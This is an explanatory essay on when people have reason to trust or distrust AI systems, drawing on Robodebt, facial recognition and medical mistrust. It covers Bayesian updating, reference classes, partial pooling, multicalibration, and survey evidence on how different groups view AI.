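Robodebt's calculation was flawed, and Centrelink also treated a mismatch as a debt until the person disproved it. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue that systems built to suspect people give those people good reason to distrust AI.

Their argument begins with the costs that operators count. An agency that screens claims pays only claimants whose probability of being honest exceeds some threshold. Suppose that paying a dishonest claimant costs the agency $1,000. If the agency considered refusing an honest claimant equally bad, it would pay anyone more than 50% likely to be honest. But an honest claimant bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal. If the agency counts this cost as only $50, its threshold rises to 1,000/(1,000 + 50), or 95.2%. It will then refuse a group of claimants even if nine in ten of them are honest.

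Knowles and colleagues describe several ways an institution's suspicion of people can sustain itself. When the threshold for trusting someone is strict, weak evidence can decide a case, so a missing signature may look like dishonesty. Officials who expect widespread fraud will take a large number of accusations as proof that the system works. People who are refused a loan never get the chance to show that they would have repaid it. Other organisations may also use the result, as when a landlord or employer checks someone's credit score.

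People who know they are honest resent being treated as suspects. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches after faulty accounting software wrongly showed that money was missing. Knowles and colleagues argue that such experiences can lead people to distrust AI in general, including systems that have improved. To prevent this, they propose that operators of AI systems practise "humble trust", an idea from their co-author, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. Operators would look for further evidence about people the system gives low ratings, approve some borderline cases to see how they turn out, and pass uncertain ones to a human.

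Knowles and colleagues' argument fits welfare, credit and policing better than medicine, because a system that reads X-rays does not judge whether the patient is honest. They present it as an exploratory theory and do not test whether it explains public distrust. Some suspicion of claimants is also justified, since money that an agency pays to cheats is not available for anyone else.

Automation lets an agency apply its suspicions to many more people, so its use of AI can matter even if its human officials would be just as suspicious. Centrelink had been checking about 20,000 income mismatches a year, and under Robodebt it sent out about that many letters a week.

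### Judging experts by their record

Most people cannot examine an AI system's training data or repeat its tests, so they have to decide whether to believe the institution that vouches for it. The philosophers Naomi Scheman and Heidi Grasswick have asked when people in this position can responsibly trust experts.

Scheman argues in *Epistemology Resuscitated* (2001) that scientific objectivity is a kind of trustworthiness. Scientists' methods are supposed to produce results that anyone can reasonably accept, whatever their place in society. But most people accept those results because they trust the institutions behind them, such as universities and hospitals. If a university treats a minority unjustly, members of that minority have a reason to doubt what it tells them, even if they find no fault in any particular experiment. On this view, the university's injustice also makes its research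 less objective.

Grasswick focuses more on what experts owe the public. In *Scientific and Lay Communities* (2010), she argues that a community's trust in scientists depends partly on whether those scientists share knowledge that matters to it. Competence and honesty are not enough if researchers never study the community's problems or never pass on what they find. In *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms* (2018), she adds that institutions do people an injustice when they fail to create the conditions in which people could responsibly trust them. Through no fault of their own, these people lose the use of knowledge that might have helped them.

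The false match rates gave Asian and Black people one reason for distrust, and by Grasswick's standard, the British police gave them another by withholding those rates. Similarly, the Australian government didn't tell people about the legal advice while it kept demanding repayments.

One objection is that an institution's conduct does not affect whether its claims are true. Penicillin cured syphilis even though the Public Health Service behaved appallingly. Scheman could accept this, because her claim is about whether people have good reason to take an institution's word. People who lack such a reason may still have other evidence. If a Black woman distrusts the police but has reason to trust an independent laboratory, she can reasonably believe the laboratory's report that new police software is accurate without changing her mind about the police.

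### When distrust carries over to a new system

An institution's record is strong evidence about a new system when the new system inherits what went wrong with the old one.

An institution's AI may use data that its past mistreatment produced. Suppose Centrelink trained a machine learning system to predict overpayments using its records of Robodebt debts. Those records list many people as overpaid who owed nothing, so the system would learn to treat irregular earnings as a sign of debt. It might still pass an audit, because its predictions would look accurate to an auditor who checked them against the same records. Mistreatment can leave other kinds of data too. The photograph that led police to Alvi Choudhury was one they had kept from an earlier wrongful arrest.

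Incentives can also stay the same when the software changes. The Australian government had counted on Robodebt to save money, which gave officials a reason to ignore evidence that the debts were false. If an agency introduces a more sophisticated system to meet a similar savings target, its officials will have the same reason to prefer settings that produce more debts.

The third thing to check is recourse. Under Robodebt, people could win an appeal without changing how Centrelink treated anyone else. If a new system has the same appeals process, its mistakes are likely to last as long, even if it makes fewer of them.

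Past mistreatment by an institution is a weak reason to distrust an AI system when the operator, purpose and safeguards have all changed. For example, a charity might offer an app that finds benefits people have not claimed. If the app cannot see Centrelink's records or report anyone to the agency, and a wrong answer wastes an hour of the user's time on a form, Robodebt is very weak evidence about whether to trust it. Robodebt would be stronger evidence if the charity were a contractor that Centrelink paid according to how many overpayments it found.

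Most cases are mixed, and people may have reason to drop one kind of distrust and keep another. The laboratory's results for the British police's new algorithm are a good reason to trust its accuracy more than the old software's. But the same police forces will use it, so Black and Asian people still have reason to doubt that officers will handle its matches properly.

The Tuskegee study supports some kinds of distrust better than others. Rules adopted after the scandal now generally require federally funded American researchers to get their subjects' informed consent and a review board's approval. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that a hospital would use an AI system to experiment on its patients in secret. If the hospital's doctors ignore Black patients' pain today, that would be a much stronger reason to distrust a system trained on those doctors' notes.

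People outside an institution often cannot tell how much it has changed. Suppose a new system would wrongly penalise 20% of honest claimants if the old problems remained and 2% if they were gone. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that they remain should expect an error rate of 16.4% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%). If good evidence of reform lowers her estimate of that chance to 10%, she should expect 3.8%, which is still nearly twice the 2% she would expect if she were certain the problems were gone. Some extra caution is therefore reasonable even after a convincing reform, until someone measures how often the system is wrong about people like her.

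### When distrust outlives its grounds

Distrust can protect people from bad institutions, but it can also keep them from things they need. *Medical Mistrust* (Shukla, Schilt-Solberg and Gibson-Scipio, 2025) reviews 95 articles, some of which describe mistrust as self-preservation for minority groups. The review also lists harms of mistrust, including late diagnosis, poorer health and a greater willingness to believe medical misinformation.

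Some of the patients in Seattle described such harms. One suspected that a respiratory therapist had tampered with the patient's breathing machine, so the patient took off the mask and unplugged the machine. Another grew up in a family that used home remedies and did not go to doctors. This patient's brother died of colon cancer, and the patient thought doctors could have stopped it if the brother had gone in time.

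If Alsan and Wanamaker's estimate is right, avoiding doctors in the 1970s did serious harm to older Black men. American health care was becoming more accessible to Black people at the time, as hospitals desegregated and public health insurance expanded. The men had good reason to distrust the Public Health Service, but that did not settle whether they should see a doctor about a chest pain, and many of them would have been better off going.

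A welfare recipient who received a false Robodebt notice may be right to think that Centrelink would wrong her again. If she stops claiming benefits for that reason, she loses money she is entitled to, and the agency saves it. She would usually do better to claim, keep her payslips and ask for a human decision if the software flags her.

Distrust is also hard to correct once it leads people to stay away. The African immigrants in the prostate cancer study said they did everything they could to avoid the medical system, so they had little chance to find out whether it would treat them well. Similarly, the lender in *Humble Machines* never learns that the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

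But mistrust can fall among people who stay in contact with an institution. *Health Care Perceptions and a Concierge-Based Transplant Evaluation* followed patients with kidney disease and found that they reported less discrimination and less mistrust of medical care at follow-up than at the start, but their trust in their physicians did not change. An institution that measured only mistrust or only trust would have misjudged how these patients felt about it.

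## Whose experience should count as evidence of reliability?

A group's experience of an AI system is evidence of how reliable the system is for that group, and it is often the only evidence its members have. But a group can experience a system as better or worse than it is, because people see few cases, never learn of some errors, and stop using systems that have failed them.

### Learning from use

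A recent migrant uses the tax app from earlier, which is right 94% of the time on average but 76% of the time for people like her. Three of the ten answers it gives her turn out to be wrong. How reliable should she now think it is?

Seven out of ten is 70%, but ten cases are too few to rely on alone, and she had some idea of the app's accuracy before she started. The usual method is to treat that starting estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier cases, add her own cases, and work out what share of the total were right. Let p₀ be her starting estimate, m the number of cases it is worth, n the number of times she has used the app, and s the number of right answers she got. Then:

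new estimate = (m × p₀ + s) / (m + n)

Suppose she gives her starting estimate the same weight as ten cases. If she starts from the population's 94%, her new estimate is (9.4 + 7)/20, or 82%. If she starts from her group's 76%, it is (7.6 + 7)/20, or 73%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs from evidence, gives the same result if the cases are independent and her starting belief follows a beta distribution. The starting point matters less as she uses the app more. After 100 uses with 24 errors, she would reach 78% from the population's figure and 76% from her group's.

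The tax office checked 100,000 answers to arrive at 94%, so her ten would barely change that average. But she wants to know how often the app is right for her, so the number of cases she treats the average as worth should depend on how much accuracy varies between users, not on how many answers the office checked. If accuracy hardly varied, the average would be a good guide to her own case and her three errors would probably be bad luck. If it varies a lot, treating the average as worth 1,000 cases gives her own experience too little weight, because her three errors would lower her estimate only from 94% to 93.8%.

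The errors a person sees are also evidence about which group they belong to. Suppose a user has a little foreign income and doesn't know whether the app can handle it. He knows only that the app is right 76% of the time for one user in ten and 96% of the time for everyone else. Someone in the larger group has a 0.6% chance of getting exactly three wrong answers in ten, and someone in the smaller group has a 24% chance. If he gets three wrong answers in ten, the probability that he is in the smaller group rises from 10% to 82%. The good experience of thousands of other users is weak evidence against this, because most of them are in the larger group.

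### Few cases and memorable mistakes

Most people use a tax app about once a year. Over five years, a quarter of the badly served group would get only right answers, and 18% of the well-served group would get at least one wrong answer. Many people in each group would therefore have an experience more typical of the other group, even if they all noticed and remembered every error.

Some errors also affect people's trust more than others. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. The system made no mistakes for some people, while for the rest it wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or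 at a random point. The researchers chose the images so that some of these mistakes would look serious and others minor.

Everyone who saw a mistake saw the same accuracy, 13 right out of 14, but their trust differed. Trust averaged 2.72 on a five-point scale when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. In the military setting, a serious mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media setting, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

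The evidence on timing is weaker. Trust averaged 3.01 after a mistake at the end and 3.11 after one at the beginning, but Freel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with robots in which serious errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), an experiment on repeated choices, people who did well at the start responded less to later runs of losses, though this difference was barely statistically significant. A migrant who gets several right answers at first might also be slow to react when the app starts making mistakes.

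The updating rule lowers the estimate by the same amount for every error, regardless of when it occurs or how serious it is. But it can be rational to give extra weight to serious or recent errors. A serious error is evidence of how much harm the system can do, which affects how accurate it must be before someone should rely on it. If the developer updates the system often, recent errors are also better evidence about the current version. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude that the system errs more often just because one of its errors was alarming.

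### Errors nobody sees

If the tax app wrongly tells someone that he qualifies for a credit, the tax office eventually asks for its money back. If it wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify, she doesn't claim the credit and probably never finds out about the mistake.

Suppose migrants discover only a third of the app's errors. In 100 uses they would notice 8 of the 24 errors and think the app was right 92% of the time. They would overtrust it by 16 points. The tax office could survey them and find that they trusted the app almost exactly as much as its average accuracy seemed to justify.

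Hidden errors are likely wherever a system decides who gets an opportunity. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives the example of a mortgage lender whose algorithm distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones in most of the population, but predicts the same low chance of repayment for everyone in one poor community. People there who would have repaid do not get loans, and may never learn that the prediction was wrong. A job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake either, and often doesn't know that software made the decision.

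### Avoidance

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People who underestimate something tend to avoid it, so they don't find out that they were wrong, while people who overestimate it keep using it and are more likely to be disappointed.

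The effect occurs even if people only cut back after bad results instead of stopping completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which people try an option whose results vary evenly around zero and average out to zero. Everyone tries it twice. Those whose average result is positive try it ten more times, and the rest try it once more. Each person then averages all the results they have seen. About 59% end up with a negative opinion.

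Someone whose first two results average +1 sees ten more that cancel out on average, so their overall average falls to about 0.17. Someone whose first two results average −1 sees only one more and ends up, on average, at about −0.67. Both were equally wrong at the start, but the second person saw too few results to correct the mistake.

Using Bayes' theorem does not fully solve this problem. Denrell proves that people who use it have beliefs that are right on average, but that when good early results lead them to try an option more often, most will underestimate it. A minority overestimates it by enough to balance this out. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2015) found a similar pattern in a model of the best possible learning strategy. Many learners became too pessimistic and very few too optimistic, but making them more optimistic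 would have lowered their expected payoffs, because trying a bad option can lead to losses.

A person who gives up on an app after two wrong answers may be acting sensibly even if she is wrong about the app. If it serves her group badly, she loses little by staying away. But if the developer fixes it, she won't find out from her own experience, so her distrust tends to persist. People who trust an app too much also tend to keep doing so when its errors are hidden from them.

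### When other people's experience helps

People with few cases of their own can make up for this by talking to others. If ten migrants with similar incomes each use the app ten times and compare results, each of them has 100 cases to learn from. This largely corrects for luck, because the lucky and the unlucky balance each other out. It also helps people who have stopped using the app, as long as others continue.

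Comparing notes does not correct distortions that everyone shares. If none of the ten ever learns of a credit they missed, their combined record will be as misleading as each separate one, and they may trust it more because it is larger. They need information from somebody who sees the right answers, such as an adviser who checks the app's results by hand or a tribunal that publishes its rulings.

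People may also be more inclined to talk about failures than successes. Suppose everyone who gets a wrong answer tells their friends, but only one in ten of those who get a right answer does. In the well-served group, 100 uses would produce 4 stories of failure and about 10 of success. Someone who judged by these stories alone would think the app was wrong 29% of the time instead of 4%. It helps to ask how many people used the app, as well as how many talked about it. Retelling can also make errors seem more common than they are. If you hear about Alvi Choudhury's wrongful arrest from twenty people, you have still heard of only one wrongful arrest. Such stories are better evidence of what happens after an error than of how often errors happen.

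A whole community can also stop learning about an option. *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions* models people who are more likely to try popular options. If most of them come to dislike an option by chance, few try it again, so the shared opinion lasts. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a similar effect in online ratings, using more than 160 million ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. People who buy an overrated product correct its rating, but fewer people buy an underrated one, so its rating is less likely to recover. According to *Collectively jumping to conclusions*, information from others also makes people more likely to gather too little evidence of their own.

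A community's testimony is therefore most reliable when it includes successes as well as failures, comes from people who used the system independently, and is about the current version. None of this research measured what communities say about AI systems, so how often their testimony meets these conditions is unknown.

### Who counts as "people like her"?

To learn from other people's experience, the migrant has to decide who is like her in the ways that matter. She might be a nurse, a mother and someone paid in two currencies, and the app's accuracy could differ for each of these groups. This is an example of the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely the next case is to go right, and everyone belongs to many such sets.

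Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, illustrates the problem with people to whom an algorithm has given a risk score of 8 out of 10. The score is supposed to mean that 80% of them will have some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan. There are eight groups of equal size, and the share who really have the outcome is:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
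| Black, aged 20 | 60% | 100% |
| White, aged 35 | 60% | 100% |
| White, aged 20 | 70% | 90% |

Emily is a white woman aged 20. The figure is 80% for white people and 80% for 20-year-olds, so an auditor who checked the algorithm by race and by age would find nothing wrong. But the figure is 67.5% for women, and 70% for white women aged 20.

One traditional answer, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group for which there are good statistics. Narrowing the group can matter a great deal. In police facial recognition, for example, the false alarm rate differed greatly between Black women and Black men, but this couldn't be seen from the overall rate for Black people.

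But the more narrowly a group is defined, the less data there is about it. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluation methods on the records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these patients, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. In a group of 6, one more error lowers the measured accuracy by 17 percentage points. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into a category such as "other". *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided 4,591 Americans into 12 groups by race and education, and treated results from groups with fewer than 50 cases as unstable.

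Lack of data particularly disadvantages a group that has to prove a system serves it badly. In *I-trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2025) propose a statistical test of whether a system's probabilities are accurate within every relevant subset of people. They assume that the system is trustworthy until an evaluator shows otherwise, arguing that challenging the status quo requires solid evidence. But if a group has only six cases, such a test will rarely detect even a serious problem, so a small or seldom tested group could be right for years that a system serves it badly without being able to show it.

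A group label may also stand in for the real cause of the errors. Suppose speech recognition software gets 20% of words wrong for people with a certain accent and 5% for everyone else, and that 70% of an ethnic group has the accent. The error rate for the whole ethnic group is 15.5%, but no member should expect that rate, because it is 20% for those with the accent and 5% for the rest. If the error rate depends only on accent, knowing someone's ethnicity adds nothing once you know their accent. Picture quality may play a similar role in facial recognition. Ethnicity is still useful information when nobody has identified the cause, or when the system responds to ethnicity itself, for example through applicants' names.

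Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right reference class. Hu cites Alan Hájek, who thinks the prospects for a theory of the right class are dim. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, and treats probabilities as the outputs of methods of prediction. On that view, two reference classes can give different answers without either being the one true probability. The migrant only needs a figure that predicts the app's errors better than the 94% does, so she doesn't have to settle this dispute. The figure for people with foreign income will predict them better, even if a still better figure exists.

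### Partial pooling

A figure based only on a small group's results is unreliable, and an average across everyone can be misleading for that group. Evaluators can combine the two with partial pooling, which gives the group's own results more weight the more cases there are.

The evaluator starts by measuring the system's accuracy for each group separately. She then estimates how much the groups' true accuracies differ, after allowing for the differences that chance alone would produce. Finally, she moves each group's figure towards the overall one:

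pooled estimate = w × group's figure + (1 − w) × overall figure

The weight w is n/(n + k), where n is the number of cases from the group. To find k, she divides the variance of a single right-or-wrong result by the variance of the groups' true accuracies. This is the updating rule with k in place of m, so k is also the number of cases a starting estimate should count as. For the tax app, k is about 16.

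Suppose a system is right 90% of the time overall, and its accuracy for a particular group typically differs from this by 5 points. The variance of a single result is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the variance between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, so k is 0.09/0.0025, or 36. If the system got 6 of 12 cases right for a small group, the weight w on that group's own results is 12/(12 + 36), or 25%, and the pooled estimate is 80%, compared with 50% from the group's results alone. If it got 76% of 324 cases right for a larger group, w is 90% and the pooled estimate is 77.4%, close to the group's own figure.

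Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version. To estimate accuracy for Hispanic women over 80, their method also uses results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those from measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

However, partial pooling can hide a real problem. If the system is right only half the time for the small group, the estimate of 80% is much too high. Pooling reduces the average error across all groups by assuming that a small group with an unusual result is probably less unusual than it looks. The estimates for groups with the least data therefore depend least on those groups' own experience. An evaluator should report the number of cases along with the estimate, and treat a very poor result from twelve people as a reason to test more people from that group.

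### Multicalibration

Partial pooling estimates how well a system works for each group, whereas multicalibration changes the system's predictions so that they are accurate within many groups at once. The developer chooses a collection of groups, which can overlap, and decides how large an error to tolerate. The algorithm in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* then works roughly as follows:

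1. Take everyone in one of the groups who has received the same prediction.
2. Compare the prediction with the share of these people who really had the outcome.
3. If the difference is larger than the tolerance, change the prediction for all of them to the real share.
4. Repeat until no group has a difference larger than the tolerance.

Hu's table can show how this works. At first, everyone's prediction is 80%. Suppose the developer lists six groups (Black people, white people, 20-year-olds, 35-year-olds, women and men) and tolerates errors of up to 3 points. The real share is 67.5% for women and 92.5% for men, so the algorithm changes their predictions to those figures. It then checks each group again. The real share is 70% among Black women and 65% among white women. Both are within 3 points of the new prediction, as are the shares for the other groups, so the algorithm stops. Emily's prediction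 is now 67.5%, which is much closer to the 70% for white women her age than the original 80% was.

The procedure always ends because each correction improves the predictions' overall accuracy by at least a minimum amount. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) proves that one version needs at most 4/α² rounds, where α is the squared error the developer tolerates. For an α of 0.1, the limit is 400 rounds.

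The groups can be any sufficiently large sets of people that a simple enough computation can pick out from the data, including non-demographic groups such as people with income in two currencies. A developer can therefore protect people according to the likely cause of errors, without having to know in advance whether the cause or the demographic label matters more.

**Multicalibration protects only the groups on the developer's list.** In Hu's table, the algorithm lowered the prediction for Black women aged 35 from 80%, which was correct, to 67.5%. It would have detected the mistake if the list had also included Black people aged 35. But longer lists take more computing. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that even checking whether a system's false positive rates are fair is computationally hard when there are too many groups to check one by one.

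Longer lists of groups can also require more data. With ordinary calibration, halving the error takes about four times as many cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving it with multicalibration takes about eight times as many if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, it again takes about four times as many.

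Companies were slow to adopt multicalibration, partly because they had to define every group by hand. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which developers list characteristics, such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the groups where predictions are wrong. Meta uses it in hundreds of models. In live tests, it outperformed a standard calibration method for 24 of 27 models. These results measure overall performance, so they do not show how much the worst-served groups gained.

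Multicalibration also requires correct outcomes to compare with the predictions, which records like Robodebt's would not supply. Two multicalibrated systems can still make very different predictions about the same person.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) offers a way to deal with such disagreements. If two models disagree about many people, we can find a large group for which they predict different average outcomes. Measuring the group's actual outcomes will prove at least one model wrong, and its owner can then correct it. Repeating this process eventually brings the models close to agreement about nearly everyone. For the few people on whom they still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest extra human attention or the benefit of the doubt.

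The same approach could help when an agency and a community disagree about a system. If the tax office says the app is right 94% of the time and migrants say about 75%, they can check a few hundred answers given to migrants instead of having to take each other's word.

### Is group-specific trust a form of stereotyping?

The charge of stereotyping is weak against a migrant who is only judging the app. It is stronger when someone else uses her group to decide how to treat her. Suppose a clinic's AI misses more illness in Black women, so the clinic has a radiologist reread all of their X-rays. The second reading could catch illnesses the AI missed, but if it takes two weeks, every Black woman waits longer because of her race and sex, including those whose X-rays the AI read correctly.

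*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) connects stereotyping with the reference class problem through the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian. Franklin was hosting a dinner at his Washington club when a white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Her mistake was to rely on the race of the club's attendants when she could see something more informative, that he was not wearing an attendant's uniform. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it selected patients by race and sex when it could identify the difficult scans directly, for example by the AI's score.

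A group statistic can also be accurate but mislead people about new cases. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a generalisation's accuracy from whether it can properly be extended to other cases. The tax app's 76% might be correct for last year's version but wrong for a new one. The philosopher Katherine Puddifoot similarly argues that a stereotype's truth is not enough to make it useful. According to Trakas (2025), in *Introduction to the book symposium*, Puddifoot thinks several factors determine whether applying a stereotype makes a judgement more or less accurate.

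Ignoring groups can also be harmful. *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions* notes that some stereotypes reflect real differences, such as how susceptible groups are to certain illnesses. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risks would serve Ashkenazi customers badly if it ignored their ancestry or gave them all the same prediction. It should use ancestry and then look for differences within each population. Likewise, if the clinic can't tell which scans are difficult, a prompt second reading for the group with more missed illness is better than treating everyone alike and leaving those patients with more errors.

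Group-specific trust becomes stereotyping when people keep using the group's figure despite better evidence about an individual. Applying the updating rule properly prevents this. If a migrant starts from her group's 76%, weighted as ten cases, and then finds only 5 errors in 100 carefully checked answers, her estimate should rise to 93%. An adviser who still told her to distrust the app because she is a migrant would be ignoring the evidence from her own checks.

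## Do groups that face more errors trust AI less?

Groups that face more errors do not consistently trust AI less. In American surveys, transgender, nonbinary and disabled people are more negative about AI than other people. Black people, for whom several kinds of AI system make more errors, are often more positive than white people. The results look different when researchers ask about a specific system. In Britain, for example, Black and Asian people are more worried than the general public about police facial recognition.

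### Attitudes to AI in general

Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, describes a survey of 742 Americans that he ran with three colleagues. They asked how people felt about AI, whether it would improve their lives or jobs, and how likely they were to use it. Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes. Transgender people were more negative than others, and women were more negative than men. Disabled people were more negative than nondisabled people, especially if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition. But Black participants were more positive than white participants.

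A group can view AI more negatively than others do and still be neutral or mildly positive about it. Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), a local news article, gives average scores on a seven-point scale of 3.84 for nonbinary people, 4.12 for transgender people, 4.96 for women and 5.32 for men. If these second-hand figures are right, nonbinary and transgender people were close to neutral and women were mildly positive, so the title of the University of Michigan School of Information's press release, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025), is too strong.

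Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*, describe a larger survey by the Pew Research Center, which questioned 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and whether people used chatbots:

| | Negative effect | Positive effect | Equally both | Not sure | Use chatbots |
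|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% | 49% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% | 70% |

Black adults were less likely than white adults to expect AI to harm society, but no more likely to expect it to do good. More of them were unsure or expected equal amounts of good and harm. Asian adults, by contrast, were more optimistic, even after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education.

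Neither survey measured how far people trusted AI, but *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) did. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked roughly 12,000 Americans for a metaphor for AI, then asked them three questions about trust. Non-white participants, and Black participants in particular, reported more trust in AI and more willingness to adopt it than white participants. They also more often compared AI to a genie or a god, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. Women trusted AI less than men did.

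These differences between groups are small compared with the differences within them. Together, race, gender, age, survey date and how often people used AI explained only 12% of the variation in trust. Knowing that someone is Black or a woman therefore does little to help predict how much that person trusts AI.

### Attitudes to particular systems

People may like chatbots and still object to police use of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a late 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents on eight specific uses of AI. Police facial recognition concerned 39% of the public, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. False accusations were a particular worry for 54% of the public, 66% of Black people and 62% of Asian people.

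Black and Asian people were right to be more worried, since the police software produced more false alarms for them. They reported this worry about a year before the public saw the laboratory's figures, so they must have had other grounds, such as reports about similar software or their own dealings with the police. The survey cannot show whether they were worried enough, because they could have known that the software was worse for them and still greatly underestimated the gap.

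Opinions of the police also matter. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) presents a Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales. Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose the technology. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81% supported it, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. From a list of concerns, 20% of all respondents chose possible bias, while 68% chose misuse or hacking. Many people therefore seem to judge who will use the software as well as how accurate it is. But the Home Office did not test whether lower trust in the police explained Black respondents' greater opposition.

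The evidence on medical AI is mixed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites a 2023 survey in which Black Americans tended to worry more than white Americans that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 Americans to imagine they might have leukaemia or a sleep disorder. They could see a specialist doctor or go to a clinic where an AI system did the whole analysis. Overall, 47% chose the AI clinic.

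Black respondents chose the AI clinic less often than white respondents, with an odds ratio of 0.73. This means that their odds of choosing it (the chance that they did divided by the chance that they didn't) were 0.73 times those of white respondents. If 47% of white respondents had chosen it, about 39% of otherwise similar Black respondents would have. Native Americans chose it more often than white respondents, with an odds ratio of 1.37, or about 55% on the same assumption.

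Robertson and colleagues note that both Black and Native Americans reportedly trust their doctors less than white Americans do. Distrust of doctors may therefore lead some people towards AI and others away from it. The survey took place in early 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when few people had used an AI system that could discuss their symptoms.

### Experience and group membership

Personal experience of discrimination may predict distrust better than race does. *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a survey of 2,039 American adults in mid-2023. Most had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly (66%) or to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them (58%).

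People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had lower odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66) and to protect them from harm (0.57). However, Black respondents had somewhat higher odds than white respondents of trusting their health system to protect them (1.37). The difference between Black and white respondents in trust that it would use AI responsibly was small enough to be due to chance.

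These results are compatible, because Nong and Platt estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others equal. The ratio of 1.37 compares Black and white people with the same experience of discrimination, the same general trust in the health system and the same education, income and so on. Suppose that 42% of white people who have not met discrimination trust the system to protect them from AI harm. The odds ratios then imply these figures for people who are otherwise alike:

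| | No discrimination | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| White | 42% | 29% |
| Black | 50% | 36% |

Black patients are more likely to trust the system than white patients with the same experience of discrimination. But a Black patient who has experienced discrimination is less likely to trust it than a white patient who hasn't (36% against 42%). If 60% of Black patients and 10% of white patients had experienced discrimination, about 42% of Black patients and 41% of white patients would trust the system. A survey that recorded only race would show almost no difference between the groups and would not identify the patients with the strongest reasons for distrust.

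The figure of 0.57 may underestimate the link with discrimination. People with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI. If discrimination lowers that general trust, it also indirectly lowers trust in the system's AI. Nong and Platt compared people with equal general trust, so their estimate leaves out this indirect effect.

Knowing a basic fact about medical AI made no clear difference to trust. This suggests that people judged the AI mainly by what they thought of the institution, as they might after institutional betrayal. But the survey cannot prove that discrimination caused their distrust. It also measured discrimination in health care, not AI errors, so it does not show that people trust AI less when it makes more errors about them.

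### Learning that a system favours men

An experiment can show how people react to unequal results, because the researchers control what each person learns. In an early example from June 2019, Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021), in *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, asked 489 people to imagine that their bank offered an AI financial adviser. Participants first learned that customers' balances grew by 20% a year on average with the adviser and 10% without it. They then saw separate figures for men and women, which the researchers varied:

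| | Men's growth with the adviser | Women's growth with the adviser | Participants who stopped being willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 20% | 20% | 1 of 124 |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 9 of 121 |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 23 of 121 |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 16 of 122 |

The average stayed at 20% throughout, so someone who judged the adviser by the population-wide standard would have had no reason to change her mind. By the group-specific standard, men should have become keener on the adviser as the bias increased, and women less keen. In the extreme case, women did better without the adviser.

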